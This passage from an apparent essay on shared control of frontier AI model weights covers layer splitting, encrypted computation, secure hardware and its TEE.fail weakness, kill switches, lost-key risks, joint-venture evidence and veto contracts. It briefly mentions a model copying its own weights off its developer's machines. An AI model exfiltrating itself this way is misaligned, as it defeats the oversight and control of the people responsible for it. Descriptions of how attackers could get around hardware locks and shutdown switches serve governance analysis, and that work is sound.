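The protection depends on how hard it is to replace the missing part. To measure this, Martic and colleagues trained a model, reset one layer to random numbers and retrained the model until it performed as well as before. They assumed that the attacker had all the training data, or the simulator in which the model had learned. Their measure of hardness is the amount of retraining required by the method that needed the least, among those they tried, as a percentage of the original training. A score of 100% would mean that having the rest of the model saved the attacker no training.

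| Model | Task | Cost of recovering full performance, by layer removed |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Recognising images | 39–44% |
| ResNet50 | Recognising images | 34–36% |
| A3C | Atari games | 11–66% |
| Rainbow, with the trained agent's stored experience | Atari games | 39–52% |
| Rainbow, without it | Atari games | 70–71% |
| IMPALA | 3D game levels | 39–51% |

The size of the missing part had little effect on how hard it was to replace. In A3C, replacing a layer with 93% of the weights took 33% of the original training, while replacing the first layer, which has less than 1% of the weights, took 66%. A version of AlexNet with 55 million weights was no harder to complete than one with 7 million. So custodians who each held an equal number of weights could have vetoes of very unequal strength.

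A partner that would settle for a slightly worse model needs much less retraining. ResNet50 regained 80% of its original improvement with between 1% and 8% of the training first needed to reach that level. This is discouraging for vetoes over language models, which use the same kind of shortcut connections between layers as ResNet50. Martic and colleagues also expect that much faster retraining methods exist, so their figures are upper limits on the retraining an attacker would need. The networks were tiny by current standards, and the percentages may not carry over to frontier models.

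If they did, splitting would turn the veto into something like a fee. A custodian could replace its partner's part for 35% of the cost of training, or $175 million for a $500 million run. The effect on investment depends on how this fee compares with the value of the custodian's work. Suppose that in the two-custodian example either party could rebuild the missing part and then find an equally good partner elsewhere. If rebuilding costs less than $150 million, each party invests 100, as though it had its own copy, because the threat to leave is credible. Above that cost, each invests 25, as under a perfect veto. A government that wanted sole control of a superintelligent model would pay far more than $150 million. Splitting could therefore discourage ordinary investment without stopping such a government, which is the party that worries MacAskill most.

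### Calculating with hidden weights

Multi-party computation offers stronger protection by letting several computers calculate with numbers that none of them holds in full. Suppose two custodians want to multiply a secret weight of 5 by 3. One holds 9 and the other holds −4. These add up to 5, but neither alone reveals the weight. Each custodian multiplies its own number by 3, and the results, 27 and −12, add up to 15. Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder and requires the computers to exchange messages, and running a language model takes a huge number of these multiplications.

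With homomorphic encryption, a single operator runs the model while its weights stay encrypted, and gets an encrypted answer. The custodians each hold part of the key and must decrypt each answer together, so they keep control over every use of the model.

In 2018, both methods required far too much computation to be practical for large networks. Martic and colleagues estimated that multi-party computation increased the computation needed by a factor of more than 24, and homomorphic encryption by a factor of more than 1,000. PUMA, a multi-party system from 2023, ran a language model with 7 billion weights, but it took about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word). At that speed, a 300-word answer would take more than a day. Later methods are faster, but probably still much too slow to serve a frontier model to millions of customers.

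Besides its cost, multi-party computation has the problem that any group with enough shares to run the model can also reassemble the weights. Six of the nine founders could agree to run the model, then secretly pool their shares and keep a copy, and the other three might never find out.

### Secure hardware

Secure hardware has much less overhead. The processor keeps the weights in a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip first sends the custodians a signed statement of which program it is running (attestation). If the signature is valid and they have approved the program, they send their shares to the chip, which decrypts the weights internally. Only the model's answers can leave the protected area. Nvidia has offered a version of this on its data-centre chips since the H100, and it usually slows a large language model by a few per cent.

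The approved program could also erase the key every 24 hours unless enough custodians sent their shares again. That would give the custodians a continuing veto over running the model, which secret sharing alone can't provide.

The weakness is that the operator has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation statements. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look protected, and the researchers showed that this also undermined the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD don't design these products to resist this kind of physical attack. A cloud customer may trust the data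 centre's owner, but a founder that wants a veto against the United States can't assume that a US data centre is safe from the US government.

Tamper-resistant cases and resident inspectors from several countries would make such an attack harder, or at least easier to notice. The custodians would still have to trust the chip maker, because a company that can certify a genuine chip can probably certify a false one. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American companies, so the United States might have a way around the lock that the other founders don't have.

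Outsiders might also steal the weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. In a joint project, the government best able to provide that help might also be the custodian most able to steal the weights.

### Shutdown switches

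If the custodians can't prevent a seizure, they might still be able to make the seized weights useless. Forethought's plan relies partly on kill switches in the data centres to do this. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders could trigger, but for a project run by the US government alone. Those people would all be inside the project, whereas a switch held by a foreign leader has to work even when the people in the building don't want it to.

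An off switch triggered by a signal from Wellington is easy to defeat, because the operator can cut the line. A safer design makes the machines stop unless they keep receiving permission, so that cutting the line shuts them down.

The drawback of requiring founders to keep renewing their permission is that ordinary faults can also shut the data centre down. Suppose each of nine founders has to renew its permission every day and accidentally fails to on 1% of days. If the data centre needs all nine renewals, it stops on 8.6% of days, or about a month every year. If it needs any six, an accidental stop should happen less than once in 2,000 years, but six founders could then keep it running over the objections of the other three.

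Switches and secure hardware are much more useful together. If the only decrypted weights are in the protected memory of running chips, cutting the power erases them, and whoever controls the building needs six shares to restart the model. If the operator has already saved a decrypted copy, they can run the model in another data centre after the switch is used. The operator might also rewire the machines to bypass the switch, so the founders would need to inspect the wiring as well as the chips.

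### Ways around the lock

An employee might leak the weights, or a thief might take them from a backup. Hastings-Woodhouse also considers a model that copies its own weights off the developer's machines. In each case, the custodians' veto would still cover the original weights but not the copy.

A party can also imitate a model without seeing its weights, by training another model on its answers. The Rainbow results show a related effect on a small scale, since the trained agent's stored experience made a missing layer much easier to replace. Custodians who use the shared model every day will accumulate many of its answers. An imitation may be worse than the original, but a partner could still use it if the others withhold consent. Limiting how much each custodian can ask would reduce this risk, but it would also reduce the income and research that the model exists to provide.

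### When a lost key blocks everyone

A lock that needs every key holder can also shut all of them out if one loses their part of the key. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic society for cryptographers, held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the decryption key. All three parts were required so that no two trustees could secretly read votes or work out the result. After voting closed on 16 November, it emerged that one trustee had lost their part. *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* (Turner, 2025) quotes the association's statement that it was "technically impossible" to obtain the result.

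The trustee resigned and the society voted again from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025). Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, notes that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the new result. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, this change cuts the chance of failure from 5.9% to 0.12%. It also lets two trustees collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

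With nine custodians and the same 2% risk, a rule that needs every share would fail 17% of the time. The cryptographers lost a month, but custodians with no other copy would lose the model and everything they had paid to train it. A custodian could also destroy its share on purpose and call it an accident. Partners can persuade or pay a custodian that refuses, but they can't recover a destroyed share this way, so under unanimity a refusal could become as permanent as a release of the weights.

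The internet's domain name system has avoided this kind of failure since 2010. It translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use, and its root key lets computers check that the translations are genuine. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate the key, which stays inside a sealed device. Another seven people hold shares of a recovery key, and any five shares can restore it. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 officers for two sites, seven recovery share holders and 12 backups. The 21 active holders come from 17 countries, and none may be affiliated with the organisations that run the root.

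Two events in 2020 tested these precautions. On 11 February, the day before a signing ceremony in California, staff found that a safe wouldn't open. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, told participants that a complete replica of the facility was available in Virginia. It wasn't needed, because a locksmith drilled through the safe over two days. The ceremony took place on 15 February, according to a participant's account in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). Two months later, the pandemic kept the key holders at home. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020), four of them sent their safe-deposit keys to staff, who stood in for them. The Register (2020) reported that this ceremony would secure the root for nine months instead of the usual three, since nobody knew when the next one could be held.

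The system survived because its operator can manage without the officers if necessary. Their smartcards are in safe-deposit boxes inside the operator's facility. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), staff force a box open if its key is missing, and every smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344. If enough of the operator's staff conspired, they could probably use the root key without any officer's consent, though it would be hard to hide from the witnesses and auditors. The risk of exposure is a strong deterrent for an organisation that depends on public trust, but a weak one for a government willing to seize a data centre openly.

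The root key is also much easier to guard than a running model. Enough officers have to be present whenever the device is active, which is practical for one ceremony a quarter but not for a model that serves customers all day. The operator can also replace the root key, as it did on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) relays the operator's announcement that the change went as planned, although some systems were reportedly affected. The old key stays in reserve until January 2027. Custodians of a model could also replace their encryption key, but anyone who had already copied the decrypted weights wouldn't need the new one.

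## What do experiments, joint ventures and past shared vetoes show?

The best evidence on whether shared control discourages investment comes from a laboratory experiment and from companies that own businesses or patents together. The officers who share control of the internet's root key don't invest in it for profit, so their record isn't evidence either way. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the American missiles once stationed in Britain are more useful for judging whether a veto holds when one party wants to go ahead.

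### Partners in the laboratory

In *Fairness and the Optimal Allocation of Ownership Rights* (2005; final version 2008), Fehr, Kremhelmer and Schmidt had students at the University of Munich choose between joint and sole ownership of an imaginary firm. Two players, A and B, each invested between 1 and 10 units. Each unit cost its investor 12 tokens and created 22, so a pair would earn 200 tokens after costs if both invested the maximum. B invested first, and A saw B's choice before investing.

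Joint owners split the value equally. Each player got back 11 tokens for every 12 they spent, so two selfish players would both invest the minimum and earn 20 tokens between them. A sole owner kept all the value and paid the other player a fixed sum. A selfish owner would invest 10 units and a selfish partner 1, and together they would earn 110 tokens. If everyone cared only about money, pairs would have chosen sole ownership.

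Most of them didn't. In one version of the game the players started as joint owners, and A could offer to sell its half to B. A kept joint ownership in 64% of 470 rounds. In another version A started as sole owner and could either hire B or give B half of the firm. A gave away half in 81% of 230 rounds. A control version was like the first, except that the pair carried on as joint owners if B refused to buy. (In the first version a refusal ended the round and both got nothing.)

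The table gives the average surplus in tokens, calculated from the reported investments and payoffs. It excludes rounds that ended with a refusal.

| How the pair reached its arrangement | Surplus | Selfish prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Joint owners from the start, A kept its half | 144 | 20 |
| Joint owners from the start, A sold to B | 117 | 110 |
| A owned the firm and gave B half | 154 | 20 |
| A owned the firm and hired B | 113 | 110 |
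| Control version, A made no offer | 131 | 20 |
| Control version, B refused A's offer | 102 | 20 |
| Control version, A sold to B | 107 | 110 |

The predictions were about right for sole ownership but badly wrong for joint ownership. When the players in the first version stayed joint owners, B invested 7.7 units on average and A invested 6.7. For each extra unit from B, A invested about 0.9 more, so even a selfish B would profit from investing fully. But in 28% of these rounds A invested only the minimum.

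Fehr and colleagues explain this by assuming that some people dislike unequal outcomes and others care only about their own earnings. If everyone were fair-minded, both players would invest fully and ownership wouldn't matter. In a mixed population, joint ownership works best because enough A players reciprocate a generous investment that B gains by making one. A hired player on a fixed wage has much less reason to be generous, since the owner keeps everything the extra work creates.

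The experiment is weaker evidence for a joint veto than it appears in the table. Its joint owners shared revenue by a fixed rule and had no veto, so neither could refuse to cooperate once the other had invested. Under sole ownership, the owner also took everything the other player's work created, as would happen if all of that work stayed in the weights. In the standard model, where partners invest in skills, a partner without ownership still keeps half of what their work creates.

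Fairness also cost A players very little. An A player who invested 10 units instead of 1 gave up 9 tokens (27 cents) and gave B 99 tokens (almost €3), or 9 cents for each euro given. In the two-custodian example, a custodian that invested 100 instead of 25 under a veto would give up $25 million to give its partner $50 million, or 50 cents for each dollar given. Many people who would make the first sacrifice would probably not make the second.

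Another doubt is that joint ownership seems to have worked well mainly for players who wanted it. In the control version, where a refusal was harmless, A tried to sell in 56% of rounds. Pairs who remained joint owners only because B had refused earned 102, slightly less than pairs in which A had sold. Selfish A players may have been more likely to make offers, or a failed sale may have soured the relationship. A founder that accepts a joint veto only because the others insist may behave more like the A players whose offers failed.

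The experiment shows that people don't always respond to a half share as the self-interest model predicts, even when the rules are simple and they play ten rounds with strangers they can't identify. But the players were students playing for at most €6 a pair in each round, so it can't show how governments would behave with a trillion-dollar project. The result also depended on A seeing exactly what B had invested, and a custodian can't easily see whether its partner has sent its best engineers.

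### Why companies share ownership

Shared control is common outside the laboratory. In a joint venture, two or more parties contribute resources to a business that none of them can control alone. According to Gattai and Natale, companies signed more than 24,000 joint venture agreements between the early 1990s and 2014, and announced about 3,000 in 2013. Of the ventures completed in 2013, about 55% were in the Far East and Central Asia, and 8% were in information and communication services.

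These counts don't show that shared vetoes are efficient. Gattai and Natale note that few empirical studies have tested the property-rights theory, compared with the many that test rival theories of the firm, largely because suitable data on individual firms are scarce. Researchers can usually find out what percentage of a venture each partner owns, but it is much harder to find out who can block which decisions, or how much each partner would have invested under another arrangement.

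Bai, Tao and Wu (2004), in *Revenue Sharing and Control Rights in Team Production*, come closest, because they read the contracts. They examined 200 joint venture contracts, all involving a Chinese partner. Gattai and Natale report that many decisions in these ventures required a qualified majority or unanimity, however the partners had divided the equity. So the partners treated a share of the revenue and a power to block as separate things, as MacAskill's proposal does with its equity votes and decryption shares. (Some of the unanimity clauses weren't a free choice. Chinese law at the time required the whole board to agree to a few major steps, such as dissolving the venture.)

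Bai and colleagues explain joint control by the risk that a partner in sole control will use the asset for its own benefit. Suppose custodian A alone controls the shared weights and can divert the computers to a private project worth $30 million to A, at a cost of $50 million in shared revenue. If A gets half of the revenue, it loses only $25 million, so it goes ahead. A's share would have to exceed 60% to make the project unprofitable for it, which would leave B with less than 40% and a weaker reason to invest. Under joint control, B can block the project without any change to the revenue split.

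Their data support a version of this model in which each partner's investment mainly raises its own productivity. The data are inconsistent with a version in which investment mainly benefits the other partner, and with some existing theories of joint ownership. This matters for model weights because the argument from embodied investment depends on work that a partner could keep and use. The contracts seem to support a veto more strongly as protection against misuse of the asset, though factories in China are very different from frontier AI.

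American data fit the same explanation. Hauswald and Hege, in *Ownership and Control in Joint Ventures*, find that US partners tend to choose either a 50–50 split or 50% plus one share for one of them. The two splits divide the profits almost identically, but only the second gives one partner control. Partners prefer equal shares and joint control when their costs of contributing are similar, or when a controlling partner could take large private benefits.

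### What happens when companies can choose

A practice can be common because the law requires it. *China’s Joint Venture Policy and the International Transfer of Technology* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2019) reports that China often required foreign investors to take a local partner, especially in high-tech industries such as cars, electronics and advanced chemicals. The arrangements included explicit requirements to transfer technology. A foreign company may have accepted a partner only to gain access to the Chinese market.

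Companies sometimes share ownership even when the law doesn't require it. Raff, Ryan and Stähler (2009), in *Whole vs shared ownership of foreign affiliates*, studied 1,512 investments by Japanese manufacturers in 22 rich countries, none of which required a local owner at the time. The investors shared ownership in 45% of cases. In just over a quarter of these joint ventures, the partner was another Japanese company, so local knowledge wasn't always the reason for sharing. The most productive companies tended to choose whole ownership.

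*The Costs of Shared Ownership* (Desai, Foley and Hines, 2004) reports a marked decline in American multinationals' use of joint ventures over 20 years. Whole ownership was most common where a company coordinated production across several countries, transferred technology or benefited from worldwide tax planning. To separate cause from effect, Desai and colleagues used changes in the rules, including the end of local-ownership requirements in some countries and a US tax penalty on joint ventures. When the rules made whole ownership easier or more attractive, companies used it more and traded more with their own affiliates.

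The finding about technology seems to conflict with the argument that a veto makes partners share know-how. But that argument applies when both partners have a lot to teach each other, and a multinational bringing its technology to a new country may expect to learn little from its local partner.

China created something like a natural experiment in 2002, when it lifted many of its limits on foreign ownership after joining the World Trade Organization. The share of manufacturers subject to any such limit fell from 14.7% to 5.5%. *Optimal Ownership and Firm Performance* (Eppinger and Ma, 2023) compares firms that became fully foreign owned after a limit was lifted with similar firms in the same industries that became fully foreign owned over the same years but had never faced a limit. This comparison removes most of the general benefit of having a foreign owner. The firms whose limits were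 lifted still gained an extra 40% in output and 7.5% in productivity, on average.

The gains were larger in industries that rely heavily on capital or skilled labour, and in those whose inputs are hard to specify in a contract, as the property-rights theory implies. This is the strongest field evidence that the wrong ownership arrangement can cause substantial economic losses. But it measures the benefit of moving from an imposed arrangement to a chosen one. Firms whose owners preferred to keep a partner aren't in the treated group, so the 40% isn't an estimate of what joint ventures in general would gain by ending their vetoes.

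Other work on China points the other way. Yu, Greenaway and Guariglia (2014), in *The more the better?*, followed 21,582 Chinese firms from 2000 to 2005 and found that joint ventures did better than both wholly foreign-owned and purely domestic firms. Productivity and profitability rose with the foreign share up to a point and then fell. An earlier version of the paper puts the turning point at 64%. A foreign partner with 64% would normally control most decisions, so even this result supports having a minority partner with money at stake more clearly than it supports equal vetoes. The foreign share may also not have caused the differences in performance, because owners choose their shares and promising firms may attract different kinds of owners from struggling ones.

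Buying out the partner doesn't reliably help either. *Foreign Buyout of International Equity Joint Ventures in China* (Duanmu and Lawton, 2021) finds that performance improves only when ownership matches the new owner's contribution and its control over management. Contracts can partly substitute for a veto. *The Control and Performance of Joint Ventures* (Mantecon, Song and Luo, 2016) finds that contractual provisions improve a venture's performance when one partner accepts a minority of board seats.

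A common arrangement might also be inefficient for other reasons. Hart and Moore assume that one partner can buy the other out, but it may lack the cash. Two competitors may form a venture partly to avoid competing, which benefits them at their customers' expense. Researchers also tend to see the ventures that survived. Joel Bleeke and David Ernst, two McKinsey consultants, found in 1995 that the median alliance lasted about seven years and that nearly 80% of joint ventures ended with one partner selling to another. Many joint vetoes therefore give way to single ownership. That may be efficient for a joint venture, but MacAskill's nine founders would want to prevent a sale to one partner.

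### Patents with two owners

A patent is closer to model weights than a factory is, because several owners can use the invention at once. Countries have different rules for what a co-owner may do when the owners have no agreement of their own.

| Country | Use the invention yourself | License it to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No consent needed | No consent needed for a non-exclusive licence, and no duty to share the income |
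| China | No consent needed | No consent needed for a non-exclusive licence, but the owners share the royalties |
| France | No consent needed, but may owe compensation | Must notify the others, who can stop a non-exclusive licence by buying the licensor's share |
| United Kingdom, Japan | No consent needed | Every other owner must consent |

None of these countries gives co-owners a veto over each other's own use. Applied to model weights, the American default would be joint ownership without a veto, while the British and Japanese defaults would let each owner run the model but require everyone's consent to share it with outsiders. The economic argument supports roughly the British and Japanese approach, because a veto over running the model does the most damage to incentives.

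But the right to use an invention is worth little to an owner that can't manufacture anything. A Japanese university that co-owns a patent with a company usually has no factory, and it can't license the patent to another company without its partner's consent. Japanese universities have therefore often asked their corporate partners for compensation. New Zealand would be in a similar position if it had a full copy of the weights but few chips to run them on.

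The American rule gives each owner a veto over lawsuits, because all the owners normally have to join a suit against an infringer. In *Ethicon v. U.S. Surgical* (1998), a company accused of infringing a patent on surgical instruments found an electronics technician whom the patent should have named as an inventor. He had contributed to only two of its 55 claims, but a US appeals court held that this made him a co-owner of the whole patent. He had already sold the accused company a licence and wouldn't join the suit, so the court dismissed it. A very small contributor could therefore defeat the main owner by selling a third party both access to the patent and his refusal to sue.

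Research on the value of jointly owned patents is mixed. *More is better* (Kristie Briggs and Mary Wade, 2014) found that later patents tend to cite jointly owned ones more often, which is a common sign of quality. *Co-ownership of intellectual property* (René Belderbos and colleagues, 2014) also found some evidence of higher value, but found that companies are much less likely to build on a patent they share with another company, as measured by how often their own later patents cite it. Sharing seemed most troublesome between companies in the same industry, which want to use the invention in the same markets. Companies that shared patents with universities tended to have a higher market value.

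These are correlations, and companies may share only their more important inventions. But the drop in follow-up work would be expected if co-owners invest less in an asset when a competitor can also benefit. The drop also occurs in countries where each owner can use the patent freely, so removing the veto wouldn't necessarily prevent it. Comparing countries' default rules wouldn't settle this, because companies that care about the outcome usually write their own terms.

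### Microsoft and OpenAI

The closest thing to a joint veto over a frontier model has been the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI set up together. Either company was supposed to get the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability level, such as GPT-4. In principle, OpenAI's representatives could help block a release by Microsoft, and vice versa.

The joint board's veto failed in the first case that became public. In late 2022 Microsoft gave some users in India a test version of Bing that ran on an early, unreleased version of GPT-4. *The New York Times*, citing former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, reported in June 2024 that the joint board hadn't approved the test. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the board hadn't reviewed it beforehand. According to Kokotajlo, the board also did nothing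 to stop the wider launch after it learned about the test. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that independent members of OpenAI's own board of directors heard about the missed approval from an employee in a corridor.

The test doesn't seem to have done serious harm, but it shows how little a committee can do when one party has the model on its own computers and no technical barrier stops it from using the model without the others' consent. Microsoft's engineers may not have been trying to evade the board, since a large company can miss an approval through poor communication, but they still ran the test without its approval.

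OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained a different block, which only OpenAI could use. Microsoft's rights covered technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Declaring AGI would have denied Microsoft access to later models, after it had invested about $13 billion. Microsoft could also block OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a more conventional company, because the change needed Microsoft's consent. OpenAI risked losing part of a large investment if the change took too long.

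Microsoft and OpenAI settled in October 2025. Microsoft received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, a promise that OpenAI would buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. An independent panel now has to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI could now buy computing elsewhere without first offering the business to Microsoft. In April 2026 the companies loosened the agreement again, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and allowing OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud provider.

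So OpenAI traded away its strongest veto before ever using it. That was probably sensible for both companies, and Hart and Moore would expect parties to do this with a veto that had become expensive. It is less reassuring for people who had hoped the clause would keep a very powerful model out of commercial hands, because they had no part in the negotiations. The October agreement also lets OpenAI release the weights of models that meet "requisite capability criteria". This implies that Microsoft could object to the release of other models, but the companies haven't published the criteria.

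The partnership partly supports both sides of the argument about investment. Neither company's power over the other stopped them from spending enormous sums together. But each also worked to improve its outside option, Microsoft by training its own models and OpenAI by arranging for data centres with other partners. The press also reported in 2024 that the head of Microsoft's AI division had complained that OpenAI wouldn't explain how it had trained its o1 model to reason. The theory of know-how sharing predicts this kind of secrecy when a partner could carry on alone, and Microsoft could use OpenAI's models without asking permission each time.

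### Two keys for American missiles

Britain and the United States once used physical keys to enforce a joint veto over nuclear missiles. From 1959 to 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles, whose nuclear warheads stayed in American custody. The two governments had agreed in 1958 that any launch would be a joint decision. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Britain could therefore stop a launch from its territory, and the United States could leave the warhead unarmed if it had not agreed to the launch.

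The block held in that nobody fired a missile, but neither government is known to have tried to fire one without the other. The most dangerous period was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when crews brought 59 of the 60 missiles to readiness. The two keys didn't prevent that preparation, and the governments never faced a situation where one wanted to launch and the other refused.

A veto was easier to enforce over Thor than it would be over model weights because neither side could copy a missile, both had people at the launch site, and the decision to launch would have arisen once, if ever. Even so, guards and keys weren't enough everywhere. When members of the US Congress toured NATO bases in Europe in 1960, they found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, sometimes with only one American soldier on guard. The United States began fitting coded locks to its weapons in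 Europe soon afterwards.

Britain's key also gave it no power to keep the missiles. In May 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the British government that American support for Thor would end in 1964, and Britain retired the missiles in 1963. A custodian that depends on a partner for spare parts, or for chips and software updates, can be left with a veto over an asset that is no longer useful.

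When American cruise missiles arrived at Greenham Common in 1983, Britain had no second key to block a launch. Margaret Thatcher's government could have had one if it had bought the missiles, but it decided that the control wasn't worth the price. Britain still had an understanding from the early 1950s that the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency would be a joint decision. That understanding had already proved narrow in October 1973, when the United States put its forces on alert worldwide, including those in Britain, without first consulting the British government. This didn't strictly break the understanding, because putting forces on alert isn't the same as using the bases.

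## Can contract terms keep the veto and restore the incentive to invest?

Custodians can set a price for a veto over model weights before they invest. Maskin and Tirole show that, in theory, the right price combined with a tax can eliminate the entire loss from underinvestment.

### A right to sell out

The contract starts with an ordinary joint veto. After both custodians have invested, a random draw gives one of them the right to sell its share to the other at a price fixed in the contract. If that custodian sells, the other gets sole control of the asset but must also pay a tax to the public. The two can still bargain and work together afterwards.

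In the two-custodian example, the plain veto produces 150 and single ownership produces 175. The formula sets the price of either share at 100. Suppose B has invested the ideal 100 and wins the draw. If B keeps its share, it gets half of the joint gain, which is 10√x + 100 when A has invested x. If B sells, it gets 100 for the share plus another 100 for running the model, because its skills save A 200 and they split the saving. B therefore does better by selling if A has invested less than 100, and equally well either way if A has invested 100.

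A custodian that cuts its investment risks having to buy its partner out at a bad price. If A invests 25 and B sells, A ends up with 75 before tax, compared with 100 if it had invested fully. If A wins the draw, B can't sell, and A ends up with 125. These outcomes average 100, so the cut gains A nothing. But a smaller cut, to about 56, would gain it 6.25 on average. Since A would pay the tax only half the time, any tax above 12.5 makes cutting unprofitable. Both custodians then invest 100, nobody sells or pays the tax, and the total is the ideal 200.

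The tax causes most of the difficulties. If A has underinvested, both custodians would rather share the tax money than hand it over. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1998), in *Sequential Investments and Options to Own*, object that for this reason an earlier version of the contract wouldn't survive renegotiation. Maskin and Tirole respond by doubling the tax. A would still have to give B half of the money it saved by avoiding the tax, so A wouldn't gain by underinvesting.

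They also assume that neither custodian can make a deal with the taxpayers. That is reasonable for two companies, but a government that pays a tax into its own treasury loses nothing, so the money would have to go to someone whom no custodian controls or cares much about.

Gattai and Natale report that options to buy or sell are common in joint ventures, but penalties paid to third parties are rare. Maskin and Tirole suspect that people worry about paying too much to taxpayers if the contract turns out to be badly designed. This would be a serious worry with AI, because the price depends on a forecast of what the model will be worth. If the market fell and the service were worth 100 less than expected, B would sell even if A had invested fully, and A would lose 50 and also pay the tax. If the service were worth 100 more than expected, A could cut its investment to 25 and B would still have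 no reason to sell.

### Without the tax

Maskin and Tirole also consider a version without the tax, in which either custodian may sell and a coin toss decides who sells if both try to. A custodian that has underinvested can now protect itself when its partner tries to sell by trying to sell too, which gives it an even chance of being the one that gets paid. Each custodian's marginal share therefore falls to three quarters, and each invests about 56. Both then want to sell, so in this example the coin toss always decides who gets the weights.

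The custodians could get the same result by agreeing at the start to toss a coin for the weights after they have invested. Each would have an even chance of keeping all or half of an extra dollar, for an average of 75 cents.

| Contract | A's marginal share | B's marginal share | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain joint veto | 0.50 | 0.50 | 150 |
| A alone controls the weights | 1.00 | 0.50 | 175 |
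| Right to sell, no tax | 0.75 | 0.75 | 187.5 |
| Coin toss after investing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 187.5 |
| Right to sell, with tax | 1.00 | 1.00 | 200 |

A contract can give both custodians at most three quarters if they can renegotiate it and pay no penalties to outsiders. Maskin and Tirole admit that random ownership sounds far-fetched, but they see little theoretical reason to rule it out. Governments would have a practical reason to rule it out, since either version could leave one of them in sole control.

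### When one custodian builds first

The coin toss suits custodians who invest at the same time, but in AI, one party often trains a model before another adapts it. For that case, Nöldeke and Schmidt propose that the first investor own the asset at the start and the second have an option to buy it later at a fixed price.

For example, suppose laboratory A trains a model and company B then adapts it for customers. All their work stays in the weights, and neither part is worth anything without the other. If A invests a and B invests b, the finished model is worth

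300 × (a/100)^(1/3) × (b/100)^(1/3).

Ideally, each party would invest 100, producing a model worth 300 and a surplus of 100. If A simply owned the weights, it would have to negotiate a sale to B after training. A would expect to get half of what the model was worth to B, so it would invest only 25, and the surplus would be 75.

Now give B the option to buy the weights for 200. If A invests 100, B can invest 100, pay the 200 and own a model worth 300, so it breaks even. If A invests only 81, owning the weights would be worth at most 180 to B after paying for its own work, and B would refuse to pay 200. They might then agree on a lower price of 90, but that would leave A with 9 instead of the 100 it could have had. A therefore invests fully. (B would want a payment for signing, since A otherwise gets the whole surplus.)

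B must be able to wait until it has invested before deciding whether to exercise the option. If it had to decide earlier, it could let the option lapse even after A had invested 100, and then bargain the price down to 100, which would only cover A's investment. Nöldeke and Schmidt also worry that B might publicly sell or destroy its option to force new talks. They suggest making the option non-transferable and leaving the contract with a notary. Alternatively, B could pay the 200 at the start and later choose between owning the asset and getting its money back, which is a form of convertible debt.

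Companies use such options. When Deutsche Bahn and a consortium led by Mannesmann set up the telecommunications company Arcor in 1997, the railway held 50.2% of the shares. The consortium had an option to raise its holding to 74.9% in 1999 at a fixed price.

Nöldeke and Schmidt show that their contract still works when the asset's value is slightly uncertain. But a frontier model's value two years ahead is very uncertain, so a fixed price could easily be wrong. Gattai and Natale describe a 2004 model by Lülfesmann in which this kind of option beats a joint veto only if the two investments do little to reinforce each other. Nöldeke and Schmidt's contract also doesn't preserve a veto, because B ends up as the sole owner when it works as intended.

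### When one partner has no money

All these contracts assume that a custodian can pay for its partner's share. A small laboratory often can't, but a plain veto may then have an advantage. *Incomplete Contracts, Limited Liability, and the Optimality of Joint Ownership* considers a wealthy party that hires a researcher with no money.

Suppose a government hires a small laboratory for a training run that would be worth $500 million if it succeeded. Working hard costs the laboratory $20 million and gives an 80% chance of success. Without that effort, the chance is 40%. The government can't observe effort, and it can't fine a laboratory that has no money. So it has to offer a $50 million bonus for success, which makes the extra 40 percentage points worth $20 million to the laboratory. If the laboratory works hard, it can expect to receive $40 million on average, twice what its effort costs.

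If the laboratory controlled the project, it could spend $10 million on staff experienced enough to give the run a 60% chance of success even without hard work. The government would then have to double the bonus to $100 million to keep the laboratory working hard. After paying for its effort and the staff, the laboratory would expect a profit of $50 million instead of $20 million. If the government had control, it might spend $10 million on changes that cut the chance of success without hard work to 20%, because it could then pay a smaller bonus. The laboratory works hard in every case and has an 80% chance of success, so either change wastes $10 million. Under a joint veto, each party would block the other's change, so neither prepares one.

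This advantage disappears if the laboratory can afford to pay for failure, because the government then doesn't need to offer it an expected profit. If the partners also make useful investments, the waste has to be larger than the loss from weaker incentives, which is 25 in the two-custodian example. The argument may apply to a start-up working for a government, but it has little relevance to the nine founders in MacAskill's plan because they all have money.

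### One operator, shared control of copies

Dividing control of the weights into separate rights can also improve incentives. Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argue in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that access to a critical resource can motivate people better than ownership can. An owner can profit by selling or withholding the resource without learning to use it well, whereas someone who only has access gains power mainly by making the right investment. Ownership can also discourage people from specialising.

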